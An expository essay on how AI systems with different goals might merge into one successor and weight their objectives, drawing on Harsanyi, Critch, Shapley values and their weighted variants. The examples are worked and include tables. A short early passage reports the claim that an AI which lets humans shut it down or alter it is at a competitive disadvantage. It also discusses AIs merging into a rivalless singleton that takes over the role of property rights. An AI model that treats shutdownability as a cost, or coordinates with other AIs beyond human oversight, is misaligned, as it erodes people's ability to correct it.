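# Shapley values and marginal contribution as grounds for weighting merged AI objectives

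## What it means to merge AI objectives, and three ways to measure contribution

In a merger of AI objectives, two or more AI systems with different goals would build one successor, give it everything they own, and have it pursue a weighted combination of their goals. That combination is the merged objective, and a party's weight is the number that multiplies its goals. Writers on the long-run future of AI have discussed such mergers since at least 2008, mostly on mailing lists and forums, as a way for powerful AIs to avoid fighting each other. Nobody has carried one out, and present AI systems do not contain a tidy statement of goals that a successor could copy. The available material consists of thought experiments and older theorems from economics and game theory.

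If the successor puts nearly all its weight on one party's goals, the merger is close to a surrender by the others. One proposal is to give more weight to the goals of AIs that contribute more to the merger. But contribution can be measured in at least three ways, and they can give very different numbers.

### Trading and merging

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) compared two ways for two companies to work together. If they trade, they bear the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, which arise because managers and staff have aims of their own.

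Dai thought merging would suit two AIs much better than it suits companies. They could create a third AI that optimizes a weighted average of their utility functions and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. (A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.) Each parent has to check the new AI only once, while they are building it. After that there are no agency costs, because the new AI has no aims beyond the ones its parents agreed on. If this is right, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might get a similar result by all adopting the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party to verify that everyone had done so. Dai noted that this version could get stuck at two blocs, since nobody would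 be left to act as the third party.

The term "values handshake" for such a deal comes from Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay he presented as April Fools' Day speculation. In it, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is thumbtacks, and the two meet. In a war, either might lose everything, and both would spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might end up weak enough for a third party to defeat, and a losing superintelligence might do something drastic, such as destroying the universe. Both might also be able to predict who would win, which would make fighting unnecessary.

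An AI that values paperclips and one that values thumbtacks could sign a treaty and take half the universe each. Alexander argued that merging would serve both better. Some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a merged AI can put each to its best use without further trading. It would also face outside threats as one agent.

Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post, responds to the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots as long as the robots kept the peace among themselves with laws that also protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace. He added that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it probably could not merge with one that does not, and so would be at a competitive disadvantage.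 On this view, the weights in a merged utility function would take over much of the role that property rights play now, and a party with no weight would be protected only if another party's goals included its welfare.

Merging might not be better than trading. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the possibility that, after superintelligence, contracts could be unbreakable and transaction costs tiny compared with the gains. Environmentalists might then keep the Earth while utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies, with each group keeping its own resources. Dai's argument for merging assumes that transaction costs stay high. If they don't, the parties may never need to agree on weights.

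### Why a weighted sum

If they do merge, a sensible requirement is that the outcome be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative would be better for one party without being worse for another. Otherwise, the merged AI would forgo something that at least one party wanted, without benefiting anyone.

The classic result is the economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It applies to a group whose members rank risky prospects by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. If the group also ranks prospects by expected utility and always respects its members' unanimous preferences, then it must be maximizing a weighted sum of their utility functions.

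Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that uses only two people and four kinds of fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a personal scale running from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann rates an apple at *a*, which means she is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob rates a strawberry at *s* in the same way. The group's scale runs from 0 for two coconuts to 1 for two bananas. On that scale, *w* is the value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and *v* is the value of the reverse.

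If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group has to follow Ann's preferences, so "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" has the value *a* × *w*. By the same reasoning "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" has the value *s* × *v*. Now imagine two ways of tossing a coin:

- In the joint toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
- In the split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry.

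Ann has an even chance of an apple in either toss and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither of them minds which toss takes place. The group must therefore count the tosses as equally good. If *x* is the group's value for "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob", the joint toss is worth half of *x* and the split toss is worth half of *aw* + *sv*. So *x* = *aw* + *sv*, which is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

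The weight *w* measures how far the group's scale rises when Ann goes from her worst fruit to her best while Bob stays at his worst. The premises don't determine the size of that rise. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy them, as do 0.9 and 0.1. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum summary, likens this to giving everyone a vote but counting some votes more. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the units of each personal scale are arbitrary too, so a weight means little until the parties agree on the scales.

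A similar result holds for machines that several parties build together. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two players, perhaps companies or states, who might jointly build a machine to act for them. He showed that a plan of action for the machine is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. The proof treats each plan as a point whose coordinates are the two players' expected utilities. Because the machine can also choose at random between plans, the points fill a shape without dents, and every point on the outer edge of such a shape is the furthest one in some direction. The weights give that direction. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the result does not determine the weights, and Critch expected the players to bargain over how much the machine would favor each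 of them.

Dai found some of the weighted sum's limits within two months of his first message. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, another gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples, and each gets nothing if its share is smaller. A successor that maximizes the plain sum will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed and drop the other, so the parent whose goal would be dropped refuses to merge. That parent would accept a nearly even chance of getting its way, which a coin toss before the successor starts work would provide. Critch's set-up allows for this, since his machine may draw a random number at the outset and choose its plan accordingly. But the toss has to be specified separately, because maximizing the plain sum gives an AI no reason to prefer a lottery over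 the better of its two options.

Differing beliefs cause another problem. Dai imagined two AIs facing a locked safe. A single attempt at the combination costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 units of utility to them in other uses, and the contents are worth 3 units. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ. Separately, each would try, since the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 exceeds 2. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance, so it values an attempt at only 1.35 and leaves the safe shut. Both original AIs can foresee this and refuse to merge. Critch worked out a general remedy, in which the merged AI should judge each party's utility by that party's own beliefs and, over time, shift priority toward the party whose beliefs better predict what the merged AI observes. So when the parties' beliefs differ, contribution could set only the opening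 weights, and later weights would also depend on whose beliefs had predicted better.

### Weights from the expected outcome of a war

Unanimity does not determine the weights, so Alexander suggested basing them on strength. If both AIs agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war and the thumbtack AI a 40% chance, they build a successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. But weights of 60 and 40 need not lead the successor to divide the universe 60-40 between paperclips and thumbtacks.

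The argument for this depends on the fallback, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here the fallback is war, and neither AI will accept a merger that it values less than its chances in that war. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Both are racing to control the first general AI. Each values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each side. A compromise could remove the suffering that matters least to the ecologists, such as that of insects no large animal depends on, and leave the rest. If both sides value this at about 60, each gains about 10 by compromising.

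Tomasik took each side's probability of winning an all-out contest as the natural guide to its share of a compromise, and he thought this probability might be roughly proportional to the side's resources and potential for growth. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who had argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement that roughly reflects their odds of victory. Tomasik did not claim that this rule was fair, since it weights compromises by power ("might makes right", in his phrase), but he saw no way around it.

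He also gave reasons the deal might fail. The two sides may estimate the odds differently, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength. A side that expects to grow may hold out for better terms, as Groupon did when it turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010. By 2012 its market value had fallen below that figure. Some goals also make gambling attractive. An agent that values matter by the square of its quantity would prefer an even chance of getting all of it, worth half the maximum on average, to a guaranteed half, worth a quarter.

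Alexander's essay also gives a reason against weighting by strength. A strong AI could have turned out weak, so it may want to be the kind of agent that treats weak partners generously, because it would then do better in the cases where it is the weak one. AIs that reason this way might give weaker parties more weight than their strength would earn. Unlike the rule based on war odds, this reasoning requires an unusual decision theory, in which an agent honors bargains it would have made before learning its own position.

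### Three readings of contribution

A contribution rule weights each party by what it adds to the joint project, whereas war odds reflect what it could take from the others by force. A party can be weak on both measures, as in Alexander's essay, where the weaker intelligences in his imagined pact also have "less to contribute". To consider contribution separately, suppose three AIs called A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units of compute (processing power) and can together produce something worth 100.

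A coalition is any group of the parties acting together, from a single AI up to all three. The worth function gives how much each coalition could achieve by itself, usually as a single number. Using a single number assumes transferable utility, meaning that the parties can transfer to one another something that each values in proportion to its amount. That is a strong assumption for an AI that cares only about paperclips. If it holds, an AI's contribution could mean any of the following.

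- Its endowment, the resources it holds before the merger. For A, B and C that is 50, 30 and 20.
- Its last-in contribution, the amount by which the total rises when it joins after all the others.
- Its Shapley value, the amount by which it raises the worth of the coalition it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could arrive.

Of the three measures, only the endowments do not depend on the worth function. If a coalition's worth equals its compute, all three measures give 50, 30 and 20, but the AIs have no reason to merge, because each can get that much alone. Suppose instead that the 100 comes from a single project that needs some minimum amount of compute, and that a coalition below the minimum achieves nothing.

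| What a coalition can achieve | Endowments of A, B, C | Last-in contributions | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth equals compute | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| 100 if it has at least 60 units, otherwise 0 | 50, 30, 20 | 100, 0, 0 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 |
| 100 if it has at least 90 units, otherwise 0 | 50, 30, 20 | 100, 100, 100 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |

With a minimum of 60 units, A can run the project with either B or C, but B and C together have only 50 units and cannot. A's last-in contribution is therefore the whole 100, while B and C each have a last-in contribution of zero because A can run the project with the other. The Shapley value gives B and C some credit. Of the six orders in which the three AIs can arrive, A brings the total to 60 or more in four, B in one and C in one. B and C receive equal shares, although B has 50% more compute than C, because the difference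 doesn't change which groups can run the project.

With a minimum of 90 units, the project needs all three AIs, because the largest pair has only 80. Each AI's last-in contribution is then 100, so the contributions total 300 for a project worth 100. With a minimum of 40 units, any two AIs could manage without the third, so all three last-in contributions would be zero. The Shapley values add up to 100 in each of these cases, which is one reason they are the usual candidate for dividing a joint gain by contribution.

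## How the Shapley value divides a joint gain

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to estimate what a player could expect from a game in which players can team up, before anyone knows which teams will form. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, compares it to the utility of a gamble, which also puts a single number on an uncertain prospect. Using the value to set the terms of a merger goes a step further, because it turns an estimate of what a player's position is worth into a rule for dividing the gain.

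### Joining in every possible order

With only a few parties, one can find the Shapley values by listing every equally likely order of arrival and averaging what each party adds. For A, B and C, suppose again that each contributes the same compute as before, but that compute has increasing returns, so a coalition's worth is the square of its compute divided by 100. Alone, A is worth 25, B 9 and C 4. A and B together are worth 64, A and C 49, and B and C 25. All three together are worth 100.

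| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25 | 39 | 36 |
| A, C, B | 25 | 51 | 24 |
| B, A, C | 55 | 9 | 36 |
| B, C, A | 75 | 9 | 16 |
| C, A, B | 45 | 51 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 75 | 21 | 4 |
| Average | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Every row adds up to 100, the worth of the full coalition, because whoever arrives last completes that coalition. The averages therefore also add up to 100, and for any other worth function they would add up to the full coalition's worth.

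The formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the same result without listing the orders:

share of party *i* = the sum, over every coalition *S* that includes *i*, of [(*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the worth of coalition *S*, *s* is the number of parties in *S*, and *n* is the total number of parties. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the coalition. The first bracket is the probability that *i* arrives just after the other members of *S* and before everyone else. The parties ahead of *i* can arrive in (*s* − 1)! orders and those behind in (*n* − *s*)!, out of *n*! orders for all the parties. With three parties, a party has a 1/3 chance of arriving first, a 1/3 chance of arriving last, and a 1/6 chance of arriving second behind each of the other two. For A this gives 25/3 + 55/6 + 45/6 + 75/3 = 50.

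### The same compute under different worth functions

Shapley assumed transferable utility and defined a coalition's worth as the amount it can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. He warned that this amount will be too low if it allows for threats that would badly harm the players who carried them out, so worth functions that include threatened damage need separate treatment.

The table below keeps the three AIs' compute fixed and changes only what compute can achieve.

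| Worth of a coalition | Shapley values of A, B, C | Last-in contributions | Sum of last-in contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its compute | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 100 |
| Its compute squared, divided by 100 | 50, 30, 20 | 75, 51, 36 | 162 |
| 10 times the square root of its compute | 45.6, 31.2, 23.2 | 29.3, 16.3, 10.6 | 56.2 |
| 100 if it has at least 60 units, otherwise 0 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 100, 0, 0 | 100 |
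| 100 if it has at least 90 units, otherwise 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 100, 100, 100 | 300 |

The squared case gives the same shares as the first row because all the gain from merging comes from pairs. A and B can achieve 25 and 9 separately but 64 together, a gain of 30. A and C gain 20, and B and C gain 12. There is no further gain when all three combine, since 25 + 9 + 4 + 30 + 20 + 12 is already 100. Splitting each pair's gain equally gives A 25 + 15 + 10 = 50. Each pair's gain is proportional to the product of the two AIs' compute, which makes the totals proportional to compute.

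With a square-root worth function, the first units of compute achieve the most, and C is as likely as A to arrive first, so C gets 23.2% of the total although it has 20% of the compute. But this case is an odd basis for a merger. Working alone, A could achieve 70.7, B 54.8 and C 44.7, which adds up to 170, while together they achieve 100. If they could have all three amounts at once, they would do better to stay apart, and a merged group could match them by splitting its compute three ways. The numbers make more sense if the three AIs would search the same ground and make many of the same discoveries. The Shapley value then divides the credit for 100 discoveries, but it is little help in deciding whether to merge.

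In the rows where the project needs a minimum number of units, parties can put in different amounts and still contribute equally, as B and C did above. The same input can also earn different amounts. C's 20 units earn 16.7 when the project needs 60 units and 33.3 when it needs 90.

Parties with equal inputs can also make unequal contributions if their inputs differ in kind. This can't happen in the table, where two AIs with the same compute would always get the same share. Shapley's example was a market in gloves. Each trader starts with one glove, either left or right. A pair sells for a dollar, and an unpaired glove is worthless. With one left glove and two right ones, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. (This is the 60-unit case again, with A as the owner of the left glove.) With one left glove and eight right ones, the owner of the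 left glove gets about 89 cents and each of the others gets little more than one cent.

In his example of a landlord and some peasants, the inputs never change and only the production method does. The landlord owns the field and does no work, so peasants without the landlord produce nothing. The landlord's share is the average of what the field would yield with no peasants, one peasant, two peasants and so on up to all of them. Suppose there are four peasants and the full crop is worth 40:

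- If each peasant adds 10, the landlord gets 20 and each peasant gets 5.
- If one peasant can bring in the whole crop, the landlord gets 32 and each peasant gets 2.
- If the crop fails unless all four work, the landlord and the peasants get 8 each.

When many small farmers each have some land and labor, Shapley found that the value is approximately a compromise between sharing the crop by land and sharing it by labor. If the crop grows in proportion to the labor used, land and labor count equally, so a farmer with 4% of the land and 1% of the labor gets 2.5% of the crop. If a small part of the labor force could produce nearly the whole crop, land counts for almost everything. The same might hold for a large group of AIs that contribute different inputs, such as chips and electricity, with the scarcer input counting for more. The approximation requires every party to be small, so it would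 be unreliable for a merger of two or three.

### Why last-in contributions don't add up

Giving each party its last-in contribution is an old idea in economics, usually in the form of a wage equal to what the last worker adds. Hart points out that this generally leads to infeasible or inefficient allocations. The squared case is infeasible because the AIs would be owed a total of 162 when only 100 is available. In the square-root case, which is inefficient, they would receive a total of 56.2 and nobody would get the other 43.8.

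Paying each peasant a wage equal to their last-in contribution causes the same problem. If each of the four peasants adds 10, wages use up the entire crop of 40 and the landlord gets nothing. If one peasant is enough to produce the whole crop, no peasant adds anything once the others are working, so wages are zero. If all four are necessary, each has a claim to 40 and the wage bill is 160.

Rescaling the last-in contributions to add up to 100 is impossible when they are all zero, as they are with a minimum of 40 units. Rescaling also makes each party's share depend on the others' last-in contributions, so A's share could fall because B had become harder to replace, even if A's own last-in contribution stayed the same.

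Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, criticizes last-in credit for a different reason. In his two scenarios involving an NGO and the Indian government, the Shapley value divides the credit the same way. It is tempting to credit only the NGO in the first and only the government in the second, perhaps because the other party is taken for granted each time. In an AI merger, the last party to sign could likewise argue that the others had already committed and that it alone produced the remaining gain. If every party is essential, each could make the same argument, and averaging over the possible signing orders removes the advantage of being last.

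Last-in contributions can be made to add up if they are calculated from a second number assigned to each coalition, its potential. Hart describes this result, which he obtained with Andreu Mas-Colell. Each party receives its last-in contribution to the potential, and the potentials are set so that these payments add up to the coalition's worth. In the 60-unit case, a single AI has a worth of zero, so its potential is zero. A and B together are worth 100, so their potential is 50, because each then adds 50 to it. The pair A and C also has a potential of 50, and B and C have zero. For all three, the potential *P* has to satisfy (*P* − 0) + (*P* − 50) + (*P* − 50) = 100, so *P* is 66.7. A's last-in contribution to the potential is then 66.7, and those of B and C are 16.7 each. These are the Shapley values, and Hart and Mas-Colell proved that this method always produces them.

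### The four axioms

The random-arrival procedure is easy to follow, but it gives parties who are all present from the start no reason to care about imaginary orders of arrival. The Shapley value is usually defended as the only rule that satisfies certain conditions people might accept for other reasons. Hart lists the four standard conditions.

1. Efficiency. The shares add up to the worth of the full coalition. This assumes that everyone joins and that they divide everything they achieve.
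2. Symmetry. Parties that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares. This assumes that the worth function contains every difference that should count. Two AIs that are interchangeable in the project get the same share even if one of them speaks for a million people and the other for a single owner.
3. Null player. A party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. This assumes that a party has no claim except through what it adds, whatever it needs or stands to lose.
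4. Additivity. If the parties face two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each.

Additivity is the least obvious axiom. Curello and Jindani (2025), in *Bargaining with transfers*, explain it as the condition that no player should gain or lose from considering two problems jointly rather than separately. Suppose the three AIs have one project whose worth equals their compute and another that needs 60 units of compute. A gets 50 from the first and 66.7 from the second, so it must get 116.7 of the 200 if they negotiate over both together. B and C therefore can't ask for more from the first project to make up for doing badly in the second.

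The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms is short, and it shows why the Shapley value splits gains equally. It starts with a game in which some coalition, say A and B, can achieve 1, and any group missing either of them achieves nothing. C adds nothing to any coalition, so C gets zero. A and B are interchangeable, so they get the same amount. The shares add up to 1, so A and B get one half each. The first three axioms therefore determine the shares in every game of this kind.

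Any other worth function is a sum of such games, each multiplied by some amount. These amounts are called dividends, a term from Harsanyi's work on cooperative games. A coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. By additivity, each party's Shapley value is the total it receives when every coalition's dividend is split equally among its members.

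Dividends can be negative. In the 60-unit case, A and B have a dividend of 100, and so do A and C. There is only one project, so all three AIs together also achieve only 100, and the dividend of the full coalition is 100 − 200 = −100. A receives 50 + 50 − 33.3 = 66.7, while B and C each receive 50 − 33.3 = 16.7.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman 1989) shows that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when they apply only to the actual game, the smaller games inside it, and the games built by adding and subtracting these. This matters because a merger might happen only once, and its parties may not care how a rule would behave in every other possible game. They do still have to accept additivity for the built-up games, most of which no one will play.

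### Young's result

The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a 1982 working paper by H. Peyton Young, replaces both additivity and the null player axiom with a condition called strong monotonicity. Under this condition, a party's share must not fall if its marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this condition, and published the proof in 1985.

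The proof needs only a weaker consequence of strong monotonicity, that a party's share depends solely on its own marginal contributions. Suppose B and C discover a side project that gives them an extra 10 whenever they are both present, with or without A. A still adds the same amount to every coalition, so A's share must stay the same. B and C each get 5 more.

The null player axiom follows from comparing the game with an empty one, in which no coalition can achieve anything. By efficiency and symmetry, everyone gets zero in the empty game. A party that adds nothing in the real game has the same marginal contributions in both, so it must get zero in the real game too. Additivity is harder to derive. Young breaks a game into the all-or-nothing games described above and proves the result by induction on the number of these pieces.

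For a contribution rule, this is probably the best of the arguments, because its main premise is close to what people mean by dividing a gain according to contribution. If the parties want shares to depend only on what each adds, to treat interchangeable parties alike, and to use up the whole gain, they have to use the Shapley value. The argument still depends heavily on symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable parties be treated alike. Hart notes that without it, other rules also make shares depend only on marginal contributions, including the weighted Shapley values.

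### Two parties

With two parties there are only two orders. A arrives first half of the time and adds *v*(A), its stand-alone worth. The rest of the time it arrives second and adds *v*(AB) − *v*(B). The average of these is

A's share = *v*(A) + ½ × [*v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B)]

and B's share has the same form. The bracket is the surplus, the amount by which the two do better together than apart. So each party gets what it could have achieved alone plus half of the surplus.

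In the squared case, A and B can achieve 25 and 9 alone and 64 together. They split the surplus of 30 equally, so A gets 40 and B gets 24. In a project that needs 60 units, neither can achieve anything alone, so the surplus is the whole 100 and they get 50 each. They would also get 50 each if one had 59 units and the other had 1, because a party's size matters in the two-party formula only through what that party can achieve alone.

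A large AI might well accept that both parties are necessary and still object that 59 units should earn more than 1. It would be rejecting symmetry, and there are two well-known, systematic ways to do that.

### Letting size count

The first is the weighted Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in his doctoral thesis, also in 1953. It assigns each party a positive number and splits each coalition's dividend among its members in proportion to these numbers. Game theorists call the numbers weights, but "size factors" is a safer name when weights in a merged objective are also under discussion, because the numbers divide a gain and do not multiply anyone's utility function. If all the size factors are equal, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

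Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, give several reasons for using unequal weights. One party may have to put in more effort for the project to succeed, represent a larger constituency, or be better at bargaining. Kalai and Samet keep efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but replace symmetry with a condition on partners, a group whose members add nothing unless all of them are present. Partners must divide their joint share as they would if it were the only thing at stake. If shares must also be nonnegative whenever extra members never reduce a coalition's worth, only the weighted Shapley values satisfy all the conditions. They state that the axioms do not determine the weights, which have to come from considerations such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience.

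AIs that agreed to use a weighted Shapley value would still have to agree on the size factors. These could be based on compute or on the number of people each AI represents. With a minimum of 90 units, weighting by compute would change equal shares to 50, 30 and 20. Each AI would presumably favor whichever measure made it look larger.

Raising a player's size factor can also reduce what that player gets. Haeringer (1998), in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, illustrates this point, which Guillermo Owen made in 1968, with a three-player game. Players 1 and 2 can achieve 12 together, either of them can achieve 6 with player 3, all three can achieve 12, and nobody can achieve anything alone. With equal size factors, the players get 5, 5 and 2. Tripling player 3's size factor reduces player 3's amount to 1.8. Player 3 then receives more of the positive dividends from the pairs but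 also bears more of the full coalition's dividend of −12, and the second effect is larger.

Something similar happens to the AIs if the size factors are their compute:

| Worth of a coalition | Shapley value | Weighted by compute | Proportional Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its compute | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| Compute squared, divided by 100 | 50, 30, 20 | 58.0, 27.5, 14.5 | 64.3, 25.2, 10.5 |
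| 10 times the square root of compute | 45.6, 31.2, 23.2 | 38.7, 31.9, 29.4 | 41.9, 31.7, 26.4 |
| At least 60 units needed | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 83.9, 7.5, 8.6 | undefined |
| At least 90 units needed | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 50, 30, 20 | undefined |

In the square-root case, every pair has a negative dividend, so A's large size factor lowers its share by about 7 points. In the 60-unit case, B gets less than C although B has more compute. Counting compute could therefore reduce the share of an AI that had argued for it.

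Owen interpreted a size factor as a measure of how slow a party is to join. In the version with random arrivals, parties with large size factors tend to arrive late, which raises their share when returns are increasing and lowers it when returns are diminishing. Haeringer proposed using the reciprocals of the size factors whenever a dividend is negative, so that parties with larger size factors take more of the gains and bear less of the losses. A larger size factor then never reduces a party's share. But in the same three-player game, with size factors of 1, 2 and 3, player 1's share is about −1.05. Player 1 would not agree to this, because it could get zero by staying out.

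The second way is the proportional Shapley value, from *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016). It also splits dividends unequally, but in proportion to what each member could achieve alone. The size factors come from the worth function itself, so the parties don't have to argue over them. With two parties, each gets its stand-alone worth plus a share of the surplus proportional to that worth. In the squared case, A and B would divide their 64 into about 47 and 17, instead of the 40 and 24 that the ordinary Shapley value gives.

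Béal and colleagues applied this to farmers who do equal amounts of work but own different amounts of land. Their rule divides the crop among the farmers in proportion to their land. If one farmer sells a plot to another, the shares adjust, whereas fixed size factors would stay the same. The farmers' labor has no effect on the division, so whether the rule is an improvement depends on whether one thinks equal labor should count.

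For AIs of unequal size, the proportional rule favors whichever AI could do most by itself. The effect could be large with increasing returns, where A has half of the compute but gets 64.3% of the total. The rule also can't be applied in some of the cases where a merger would be most useful. If no AI can achieve anything alone, the stand-alone worths are all zero and there are no proportions to use. If B and C could achieve only 1 and 2 units of worth alone, the rule would apply, but it would give C twice as much as B from any gain they made as a pair, even if the gain were far larger than those amounts.

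## Turning a share of the gain into a weight in the merged objective

Every rule in the previous section produces a division, such as 50, 30 and 20. A merged AI needs weights, and it divides the resources to maximize its weighted sum. Parents who have agreed on a division must therefore find weights that would lead their successor to carry it out. Using the shares themselves as weights usually leads to a different division.

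### What weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to

Suppose A and B merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their successor can split its resources between their goals in any proportion. The split depends on how quickly each party's utility levels off as its share grows. In this table both parties have the same kind of utility function, and *x* is the fraction of resources spent on a party's goals.

| Utility from a fraction *x* | A's share | B's share |
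|---|---|---|
| *x* (linear) | 100% | 0% |
| *x* to the power 0.9 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Square root of *x* | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| Logarithm of *x* | 60% | 40% |
| −1/*x* | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The successor puts each unit of resources where it adds most to the weighted sum. With linear utilities, a unit always adds 0.6 if it goes to A and 0.4 if it goes to B, so A gets everything. If utility levels off, each further unit for A adds less than the one before, and the successor stops favoring A once a unit would add the same on either side. With logarithmic utilities, the marginal utility of a share is 1 divided by that share, so A's share *x* satisfies 0.6/*x* = 0.4/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.6. With square-root utilities, the ratio of A's share to B's is the square of the ratio of their weights, or 2.25 to 1.

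Of these five functions, only the logarithm makes the shares equal the weights. This is a problem for Alexander's treaty, in which a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI with 60-40 odds in a war build a successor with a 60-40 mix of their goals. A paperclip maximizer, as usually described, values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first. If the thumbtack AI values thumbtacks the same way, and the same matter serves either purpose equally well, the successor makes only paperclips.

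We can also calculate weights from shares. In the project that needs 60 units of compute, the Shapley values of A, B and C are 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7, a ratio of 4:1:1. The weights that produce this split depend on the utility functions, even though A's contribution stays the same. With logarithmic utilities, the weights are also 4:1:1. With square roots they are 2:1:1, so A's weight is 0.5. With −1/*x* they are 16:1:1, so A's weight is 0.89.

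### Fixing the utility scales

These figures also depend on the arbitrary units each party uses for its utility. If A multiplies all its numbers by 10, its preferences stay the same. But when both parents have logarithmic utility, a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will now give A 94% of the resources instead of 60%. To restore the 60-40 division, the parents have to divide A's weight by 10 and leave B's unchanged. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.13 and 0.87. Someone who saw these weights without knowing the scales would probably conclude that B had got the better deal.

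There are two problems with the obvious remedy of putting every party on a scale from 0, for getting nothing, to 1, for getting everything, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk did with fruit. It is impossible for logarithmic utilities, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It also doesn't make equal weights mean equal treatment. If A's utility is the square root of its share and B's is linear, both fit the scale, but a successor with equal weights gives A a quarter of the resources and B three quarters. A quarter is enough to give A half its maximum utility, and any further resources would add more to B's utility than to A's.

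The parties also have a motive to manipulate the scales. A player might misreport its beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect its utility, which Critch listed among the problems his theorem leaves open.

### Linear utilities and a lottery over weights

When utilities are linear, weights can't single out a 60-40 split on any scale. If one party's weight is even slightly larger in comparable units, that party gets everything. If the weights are equal, every division has the same weighted sum, so the successor has no reason to prefer 60-40 to 10-90. The parents could add 60-40 as a tie-breaking rule, but a tiny error in either weight would remove the tie, and the rule would not apply.

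Having different kinds of resources helps only a little. Suppose half of the stock is twice as useful to A as to B, and the other half is twice as useful to B. The successor gives each party the half that suits it as long as A's weight is between one third and two thirds. Above two thirds, A gets both halves. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same division as weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and no weights reliably produce anything between an even split and one party getting everything.

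For this reason some forum writers have proposed that parties bargain over a probability distribution on weights, then draw the actual weights from it once, at the merger. In a 60-40 agreement between two linear parties, the draw would give A the larger weight with probability 0.6. With Shapley values of 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7, A would have a two-thirds chance of winning, and B and C a one-sixth chance each. A party with linear utility would not object, because it values a 60% chance of everything as much as a certain 60%. A party with square-root utility would object, because it values that gamble only as much as a certain 36%. The draw would also have to wait until all parties had handed over their resources, or a loser could take its own back.

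Critch also suggested getting around the problem by slightly altering the parties' utility functions so that they level off. If each party's utility were its share to the power 0.99, which is nearly linear, weights of 0.501 and 0.499 would then produce a 60-40 division. An error in the third decimal place of the weights would change the division substantially.

### Shapley's method for finding both at once

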